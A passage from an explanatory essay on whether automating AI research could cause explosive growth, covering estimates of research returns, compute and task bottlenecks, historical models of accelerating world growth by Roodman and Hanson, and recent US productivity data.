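Most of the central estimates of r are slightly above 1, but only one estimate's range lies entirely above 1. The data are also poor. For example, Tadepalli's staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the figures for the main efficiency estimate run from April 2024 to November 2025. Still, the estimates make a very low r look unlikely, unless the slowest measure of efficiency is the right one.

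Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also put the returns to research at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. They then asked whether today's AI, which only assists human researchers, can already sustain an acceleration. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Raising the score by one point requires an efficiency gain of about 15%, so the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of that productivity gain was 9%, though it was rising. This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026, but not against one after full automation.

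Hardware could also become part of the loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chip loops are probably stronger than the software loop, but slower because they require building factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback from higher output, which pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

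### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that such forecasts underestimate how difficult research becomes. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain.

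Ideas do get harder to find, but the growth equation already accounts for this. Harder ideas mean that β is above zero, and an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Thorstad's own example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Chips doubled every two years, or about 21 times over the same period, which puts r at roughly 5. Even though the easy ideas were running out, the returns were far above what an explosion would need if chips could do all the research themselves.

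*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that most of the evidence on falling research productivity concerns particular products. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement, so research as a whole may get harder more slowly than research on any one product.

Thorstad's better argument is that high returns today do not show that returns will stay high while machine intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, as advocates of the singularity hypothesis expect it to. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when the average person invented nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that Turing's case is a single observation from the beginning of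 computing, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries.

An estimate of r has the same weakness, since it averages over a decade or so of progress made mostly by people. Davidson and Houlden deal with this by including a ceiling. They assume software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Nobody has measured where the ceiling is. If it is low, the line would rise steeply for a short time and then flatten.

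Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a problem for anyone who uses growth in computing power to measure growth in intelligence. The objection matters less for the labour explosion, which needs only more workers of the same quality.

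The trend could break even if Thorstad is right about the singularity. He separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. The claim that a technology's growth rate would quadruple, as in the example with r at 0.75, would be one of these.

### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stayed the same, many of them would have to wait to test their ideas.

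Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Measured in logarithms, software efficiency at a leading lab grew by about 1.1 a year, staff by 0.85 and computing power by 1.3. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of about 1.3. But if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is just under 1. Automation would expand only the staff third, which cuts the strength of the feedback to about 0.3. By the formula above, growth would become about one and a half times as fast but would not explode.

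That calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips, however few chips there are. If they can't, progress has a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a formula common in economics, treating chips and researchers as moderately poor substitutes. Under that formula, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Such a limit would rule out a singularity, but a permanent 30-fold boost to research would still cause a huge level shift. In the growth equation with β at 0.8, it would lift the technology to about 70 times its old trend line.

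There is little evidence on how well researchers can substitute for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a model, which gave conflicting answers. As Tadepalli describes the results, one version implies that researchers and chips are good substitutes, and the other that they are useful only in fixed proportions.

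Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. This is true for experiments of a given size, but if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, the growth in experiment size cancels the gain. Cunningham and colleagues say nobody knows whether the tests have to be that large, and suggest that labs randomly give some teams extra researchers or chips and compare their progress.

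### Tasks that stay with people

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 how a few unautomated tasks can hold back a whole economy. When every task is necessary, making some of them almost free mostly increases the importance of the rest. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Thorstad applies the point to algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the other tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast.

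Tadepalli built a model of AI research on the same foundation. Earlier models imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so distinguishes between how many research tasks AI can do and how cheaply it can do them. If people must do a share h of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by a factor of at most

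(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With σ at zero and a tenth of the tasks left to people, the limit is Thorstad's factor of ten. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370.

An explosion can't happen if humans must always do a fixed share of AI research tasks. But that share could keep shrinking, and whether an explosion follows would depend on how fast it shrinks. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the speed from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth in horizons to better software. He concludes that the human share is shrinking about three times as fast as an explosion requires,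 with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 8.2 times.

This answers the objection only if a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty. Choosing which line of research to pursue might take an experienced scientist an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both fast automation and an r above 1 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, automation was fast enough in 85% of the draws, r was above 1 in 56%, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Better data on efficiency would help most, since efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model leaves out experiments, so it doesn't address the previous objection.

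Partial automation could speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI that is good at improving only some of the algorithms used in training. Those improvements can run out. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can be made at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress would surge while AI made these improvements, then slow to the pace at which the other algorithms improve, leaving a one-time gain but no lasting increase in the growth rate.

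They also point out that AI might get much better at AI research without getting much better at other work. The trend in AI efficiency could then bend sharply while the trend in income per person hardly changed. Consistent with this, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth in the economy as a whole, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

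### The time each cycle takes

Some steps in research have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) of Epoch AI gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In the growth equation, however, enough effort can produce any growth rate.

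Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and better coordination tools can raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they learn. But they also share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

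*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one. Fermi's reactor shows why this matters. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the count took two minutes to double only because the reaction depended on a small proportion of neutrons that emerged after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

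The growth equation has no generation time, because effort and technology feed into each other continuously. Real improvements arrive in steps, and a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity, however large they are. A singularity therefore needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the first cycle takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. But if the cycles last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there would be no singularity even if each cycle multiplied the technology by more than the last.

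Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity, as in Kurzweil's double-exponential curve. The usual equation can't produce such growth, because all its faster-than-exponential solutions reach infinity in finite time. With a minimum generation time, superexponential growth normally has no singularity.

Eth and Davidson argued that although training each new model can take months, more efficient algorithms would shorten training too, so each cycle could be quicker than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that cycles could become much shorter but finds it very unlikely that their length could approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The quickest cycles probably also offer the least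 room for improvement.

If each cycle then improved the technology by a similar factor, growth would start at the human rate, accelerate as machines shortened the cycle, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once the cycle could get no shorter. Eventually the technology would approach some limit and level off.

Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, but every later one takes a month. Computer speed then no longer reaches infinity at the end of year four, as it did in the original example. By that point the line on a logarithmic chart is straight again, and 24 times as steep as on the old trend. After five years, computers are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with six times on the old trend.

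## Has growth over ten thousand years followed one curve or several?

In some models of machine research, growth settles at a new constant rate, while in others it keeps accelerating. World economic growth has already accelerated enormously, so history might show which is more likely.

The percentage growth rate of world output has risen over the past 12,000 years, so a single exponential curve does not fit the record. Roodman puts output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, assuming four million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. Output therefore doubled about 15½ times, or once every 780 years on average, but the latest doubling took only the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If output had always doubled every 19 years, it would have been $1.6 billion in about 1725.

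Participants in this debate agree that growth accelerated. They disagree about whether one process kept accelerating throughout or growth jumped a few times from one steady rate to a much faster one.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known single-curve forecast came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their formula as

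N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where N is the population and t is the date. With an exponent so close to 1, this is practically the simple hyperbola described earlier, and it reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper put the error at five and a half years either way.

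About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) cites UN projections of 8.30 billion people on 1 July and growth of 0.83% a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. Von Foerster's formula gives about 131 billion for the middle of 2025.

Von Foerster probably didn't expect his "doomsday" prediction to come true. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster suggested in his paper's discussion section that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population under control. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children, which is what happened.

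The formula worked for longer than its reputation suggests. The historian Alan MacEachern, whose *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) describes the paper's worldwide press coverage, told Gibbs that its projections stayed fairly accurate until around 1993. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

But the population growth rate had peaked long before, in 1963, at just over 2% a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The formula's growth rate was only about 1.6% that year and didn't pass 2% until 1977. Population therefore grew faster than the formula predicted at first, began growing more slowly than predicted in the late 1970s, and fell below the predicted size in the 1990s. Someone comparing only population size with the formula would have noticed the change about thirty years late.

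### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason why population might follow a hyperbola. People can share an idea without using it up, so a single invention can raise productivity everywhere. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, and better technology mainly allowed more of them to survive, so population grew in step with technology.

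Suppose that technology A grows at the rate aP, where P is population and a is a constant, and that the population the world can feed is proportional to Aᵏ. Population then grows at the rate

k · aP

which is proportional to its own size, as on a simple hyperbola. This is the feedback loop from the models of machine research, with people in place of AI workers. It weakened when richer families began having fewer children, because extra output no longer produced as many extra people.

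Roodman studied world output instead of population because he considered it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can then add four units to each input, which triples the inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36. In the next generation, output rises 49-fold.

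If technology stayed fixed in this example, output would double every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate regardless of how rich the economy is. Because the model assumes steady growth, we can't use it to determine whether steady growth will last.

### Roodman's curve with random shocks

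Roodman fitted a model with this kind of feedback to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form, the growth rate is

g = s · yᴮ

plus random shocks, where y is output and s is a constant. As in Sandberg's growth law, whose φ equals B + 1, growth is exponential if B is 0 and reaches infinity at a finite date if B is above 0. Roodman's estimate of B was about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

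The shocks represent events like plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last in the model because an event that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman ran 20 simulations from 10,000 BCE. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one, but still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. In a larger set of 10,000 simulations, actual historical output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the median date for infinite output was 1527.

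When Roodman started the simulations from 2019's actual output, the median date for output to explode was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the model has the right structure, which is the main thing in doubt.

Roodman then checked how well the model would have forecast the past. For 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier data and looked at where actual output fell among the simulated forecasts. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no pattern over time.

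The forecast errors followed a pattern. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of forecasts based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts already took account of the earlier acceleration. Three such results in a row would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. The four results since 1990 were all low in the forecast range.

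Roodman's model is the most careful version of the single-curve reading, and it fits the whole record well. But Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past and was faster than the model predicts, while recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

The slow growth since 1990 looks less odd next to the smooth version of the curve, which leaves out the shocks. Roodman's figures imply that this curve stood at about $42 trillion in 2007 and $79 trillion in 2019. Actual output was about $50 trillion in 2007, above the curve, and $74 trillion in 2019, slightly below it. But the curve was growing at about 6.4% a year by 2019, while actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. So, like world population in the early 1990s, world output in 2019 was close to the hyperbola but growing too slowly to stay there.

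A comment quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy doubled three times after 1965, while its growth rate fell from around 6% a year to about 3.5%. The commenter thinks this is unprecedented and takes it as weak evidence that the fastest growth is behind us. With B at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. But the comparison starts from a boom, since growth on the smooth curve in 1965 was only about 2%.

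Like Sandberg, Roodman doesn't read the infinity literally, but he takes it as a sign that the economy is unstable. When he added natural resources to a related model, the growing economy used them up, and output exploded and then collapsed.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Population growth also seems to have changed around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently until about 1693, when it switched to a much steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Without that switch, there would be about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion.

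Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, on the assumption that humanity first had to pass six difficult steps. Yakovenko's forecast has done less well than his date for the break. He expected population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but on UN figures it reached that level in 2025 and was still growing in 2026. (Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.)

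Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the whole record of world output as a few periods, each with a constant growth rate. He used 54 estimates going back to two million BCE, and called the three main growth modes hunting, farming and industry.

The simplest way to combine modes is to add them. Suppose that an old economy doubles every 900 years, and that a new sector, a thousandth of its size, doubles every 15 years. For most of the first century, the new sector is too small to affect the total much. After about 150 years, the two are nearly the same size, and a few decades later the new sector makes up almost everything. Growth in the total has accelerated, even though neither part's growth rate changed.

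Adding the modes doesn't allow for transitions that are especially sudden or gradual. Hanson therefore preferred the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a is 1, this is simple addition. A higher a makes the transition more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson's fit put a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggested that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

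Hanson fitted the record both ways. The version that adds terms together needed four of them, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. Both versions of the table start with the growth of the largest animal brains, which he used as a reference point for the period before humans.

| Mode | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred formula | Speed-up | Doubling time, simple addition | Speed-up |
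|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 | 230,000 years | 148 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 | 860 years | 267 |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 15 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 | 15 years | 3.9 |

Hanson reported an average error of less than 2% for each version, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison unfairly favours the modes, because they have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola and would fit better even if the hyperbola were right.

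Hanson also tested his models using only data up to 1900. The version with addition forecast a 35-fold increase in output over the next century, and the actual increase was 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only a 22-fold increase because it put the transition to industry too late, although its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed.

Since then, the preferred version has predicted growth poorly. It implies that the economy is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12% a year, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. Paul Christiano noted in a later discussion that recent slow growth is surprising under Hanson's model as well as under a hyperbola.

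### The next mode

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by the three speed-ups in his preferred version gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

The date is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as earlier modes, the next transition would come in 1976, 1996 or 2072. Another way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a transition was likely within a century if faster growth was possible at all.

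J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, has pointed out that the forecast becomes much milder if the jumps are getting smaller. In Hanson's version with addition, growth sped up by factors of 267, 15 and 3.9 in the last three jumps. Another speed-up of 3.9 would reduce the doubling time from 15 years to about 4, which is growth of about 19% a year. If the factor shrank again, to 2, the doubling time would be seven or eight years, a clear change in slope that few people would call a singularity.

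Hall's forecast depends on counting industrialisation as two jumps. Hanson thought the 58-year mode was probably a result of forcing a gradual transition into a sum of exponentials. If so, there was one jump, by a factor of about 144, and the speed-ups haven't been shrinking. With so few jumps to compare, counting industrialisation as two instead of one changes the forecast from weeks to years.

Hanson attributes the jumps to kinds of growth that become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Science might therefore have been an early part of the industrial mode. Computer hardware, which doubled every one or two years, might similarly be an early part of the next mode. But Hanson added that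 fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the rest of the economy begins to limit them, so finding one is weak evidence of a new mode.

Roodman objected that little theory supports the modes. Taken literally, Hanson's equation implies that every economic revolution was already present as a tiny, growing part of the economy two million years ago. Roodman also noted that the modes again imply a singularity if they continue. After a mode with a doubling time of about two weeks, the next one could arrive within months and have a doubling time of hours or less. Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits first.

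### Can ancient data settle it?

Both readings rely on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that these estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. For example, he traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

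Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700. The range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential growth (B = 0) and substantial acceleration. B was not clearly above zero until he added data from around 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the earlier period too, but that result depended mainly on one estimate, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

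Adding the modern data does not solve the problem. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown steadily at 2% a year, the same method would still give a B above zero. So a good fit to the whole record doesn't show whether growth accelerated over a long period or jumped once.

Christiano accepted much of this, and his own arithmetic shows that an error of a factor of two or so in the Roman-era population could create or remove the acceleration in growth. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. In Yakovenko's data, population grew only about 130-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1693, so growth must have accelerated. But if population merely doubled between 0 and 1500, the same rate would imply growth of about 100-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is believable.

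Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Many show a rapid rise over a few thousand years, often followed by a plateau or decline, which looks more like a series of jumps than one smooth curve. Christiano distrusts these estimates because changes in how people live also change the remains they leave behind.

If the ancient data are this poor, the choice between models depends heavily on which one seemed more plausible to begin with. Christiano prefers continuous but noisy acceleration because it is simpler than three growth rates with two jumps. He adds that growth accelerated steadily after 1500, when the data are better, and that three exponentials fit that period terribly.

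Garfinkel replied that a transition that spread unevenly between countries could produce the same pattern. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, also boosted populations in Europe and China after 1500. The later figures are not very precise either. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

### Why Britain and not China?

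Garfinkel leans towards treating the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked, as most prominent economic historians seem to. One reason is that a very large share of the key inventions came from Britain. China had something like thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology, but historians generally think it made little technological progress in the same period. This is hard to explain with a theory in which more people produce more ideas.

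The historian Robert Allen gives other causes. Trade raised British wages, and Britain had unusually cheap coal, so machines that saved labour were worth inventing there. Farming societies had got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, which limited how much energy they could use. Fossil fuels removed that limit. But Garfinkel notes that coal hardly mattered to growth before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain a break in about 1700, as Yakovenko proposed.

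Christiano does not find it very puzzling that Britain industrialised first. Over ten thousand years, a lead of several centuries could be chance, and he thinks China could well have industrialised within another 500 or 1,000 years. Roodman's simulations partly support him, since in them chance alone moved the take-off by thousands of years. But this argument makes the single-curve theory harder to test, because a theory that allows errors of several centuries is compatible with almost any account of what happened in 1750.

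Roodman made a different objection. Garfinkel mainly disputed Kremer's claim that growth rises in proportion to population, which requires B to be 1. But growth reaches infinity whenever B is above 0, and Garfinkel's range for the period before 1700 doesn't rule out a positive B. Roodman agreed that acceleration might come in episodes, and saw a significant chance that all of them are in the past.

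The economic historian Anton Howes suggested that both sides might be describing the same thing at different scales. As in Kurzweil's account of computing, the gains from any one invention run out and others have to take over. Total growth looks exponential when these gains come in quick succession and stagnant when they are further apart. Another participant thought that people might already have made most of the transformative inventions, in which case the Industrial Revolution would be the steep part of an S-curve.

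After following this debate, Karnofsky still considered the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth in *A note on historical economic growth*. The evidence for a break in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution seems stronger, since even Roodman's hyperbolic model underestimated nineteenth-century growth three times in a row. Whether growth was accelerating before then remains unknown.

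### What each reading implies for another break

If growth has followed one accelerating curve, an explosion would be a return to the long-run pattern, and the steady growth of recent decades is the anomaly. Falling birth rates plausibly caused this anomaly by weakening the link between output and the number of people generating ideas. AI could restore that link if higher output paid for more machine researchers, and Roodman considered AI the most plausible route to another explosion. But the slowdown could also be permanent, as it has been for population.

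If growth has come in modes, long periods of steady growth are normal and are little help in predicting when the next break will come. There have been only two jumps between economic modes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps alone would make another more likely than not, but we can't use them to predict reliably when it would come or how large it would be. If industrialisation was a one-time change, there may be no reason to expect another jump.

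The two readings also differ on how much warning there would be. On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, growth rises from 3% a year 60 years before the end date to 6% with 30 years left and 18% with ten, so the acceleration would be visible for decades. Hanson's illustration of a new mode begins in 2041, when the mode raises the world's growth rate by about 6%, for example from 3% a year to 3.2%. The year before, the effect is less than a fifteenth as large. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

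## Has income per person in the United States left its long-run line?

US income per person is still close to the line it has followed since 1870, although the speed of world growth has changed enormously over ten thousand years. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, put real GDP growth at 2.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The US population grows by about half a percent a year, so income per person rose by roughly 1.6%, slightly less than the long-run rate of 1.9%.

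Output per hour of work, however, has grown faster since 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022. This could be the start of a departure from the long-run line or another short-term fluctuation around it.

### The case for extending the line

Wynne and Derr point out that growth averaged 1.9% despite two world wars, the Great Depression and the Great Recession. Electrification, engines and computers seemed at least as important in their day as AI does now. Since none of them permanently changed the slope, the natural starting assumption is that AI won't either.

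The economist Charles Jones measured this stability in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was off by only about 5%, which is an error of less than 0.1 percentage points in the annual growth rate over 58 years.

The test would have given a much worse result at other dates. By 1933, income per person was more than a quarter below its 1929 level. Productivity growth has also had long fast and slow periods. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), put growth in output per hour at close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% again from 1996. Each change in slope lasted a decade or more, and the changes roughly cancelled out. Jones's result therefore supports extending the line over half a century or longer,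 but is less useful for predicting the next ten years.

### A line that took more and more research

The strongest reason to doubt the extended line is that research effort had to grow rapidly to keep it straight. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided US productivity growth by the amount of research behind it. They found that research effort had increased about 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth from each unit of effort had fallen about 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research every 13 years to keep growth constant.

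On this account, the 1.9% results from two large trends that happened to offset each other, and it could change if either of them did. Horii cites a 2022 prediction by Jones that growth will eventually end, because population, education and the share of people doing research all have upper limits. If AI added enough research effort, the line could instead become steeper. In November, Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. He also warned that the returns on AI investment could disappoint.

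### Was it ever an exponential?

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) disputes that the line is straight. He studied total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Since 1947, US TFP has risen each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level, rather than of its current level. On a logarithmic chart, this produces a line that gradually flattens. The growth rate falls by half in about 40 years and reaches 1% after 60.

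Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983, George and Daniela, who have the same data from 1947 onwards. George assumes growth by a constant percentage, and Daniela assumes growth by a constant amount. Their models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but Daniela's forecast for 1984 to 2019 is much better. Only George sees a puzzling slowdown in those years. In a sample of 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's.

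Income per person is not the same as TFP. When TFP rises, it becomes worthwhile for firms to install more equipment, so output per hour grows faster than TFP, and its yearly gains get larger. In Philippon's simplest version, the growth rate of output per hour is TFP growth divided by 0.7. His figures imply that in 2026 TFP grows by about 0.8% and output per hour by about 1.2%. If his trend is right, continued growth of 1.9% would be an acceleration.

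In his account, the yearly increments in productivity stayed the same for long periods but jumped around 1930, after electrification had spread through US industry. For the years before 1890 he used British data, which show jumps in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. Horii points out that, on this theory, growth can continue in the long run only if such jumps keep coming and the increments keep getting larger. If AI caused the next jump, it might only return productivity to an exponential path.

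Horii adds a complication about how GDP is measured. Statisticians calculate each year's growth rate by comparing the quantities of goods in two neighbouring years at the same prices, then compound these rates to get the level of GDP. A steady growth rate therefore produces an exponential series. In Horii's model, measured GDP grows at a steady rate even though the same number of new goods appears each year and no good's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

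Philippon's evidence is good for TFP after the war, and it weakens the case that growth at a fixed percentage is a law. But it doesn't show that research productivity has held steady. Philippon notes that Alexey Guzey and colleagues challenged Bloom's result because it depends on how researchers measure productivity. But if a much larger research effort has produced the same increment every year, each researcher still contributes much less than before.

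### Productivity since 2023

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the fastest growth since 2020, and well above the first estimate of 3.6%. But quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from its earlier slowdown, but is only slightly above its post-war average.

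Li's figures for the business sector show where the recovery came from:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | TFP growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has recovered more than half of its decline after 2004, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has recovered very little. About 1.3 percentage points of the recent 2.5% growth in output per hour came from investment and from using equipment and workers more intensively. TFP growth is also close to the 0.8% that Philippon's trend implies, although Li's series adjusts for changes in workers' skills and Philippon's does not.

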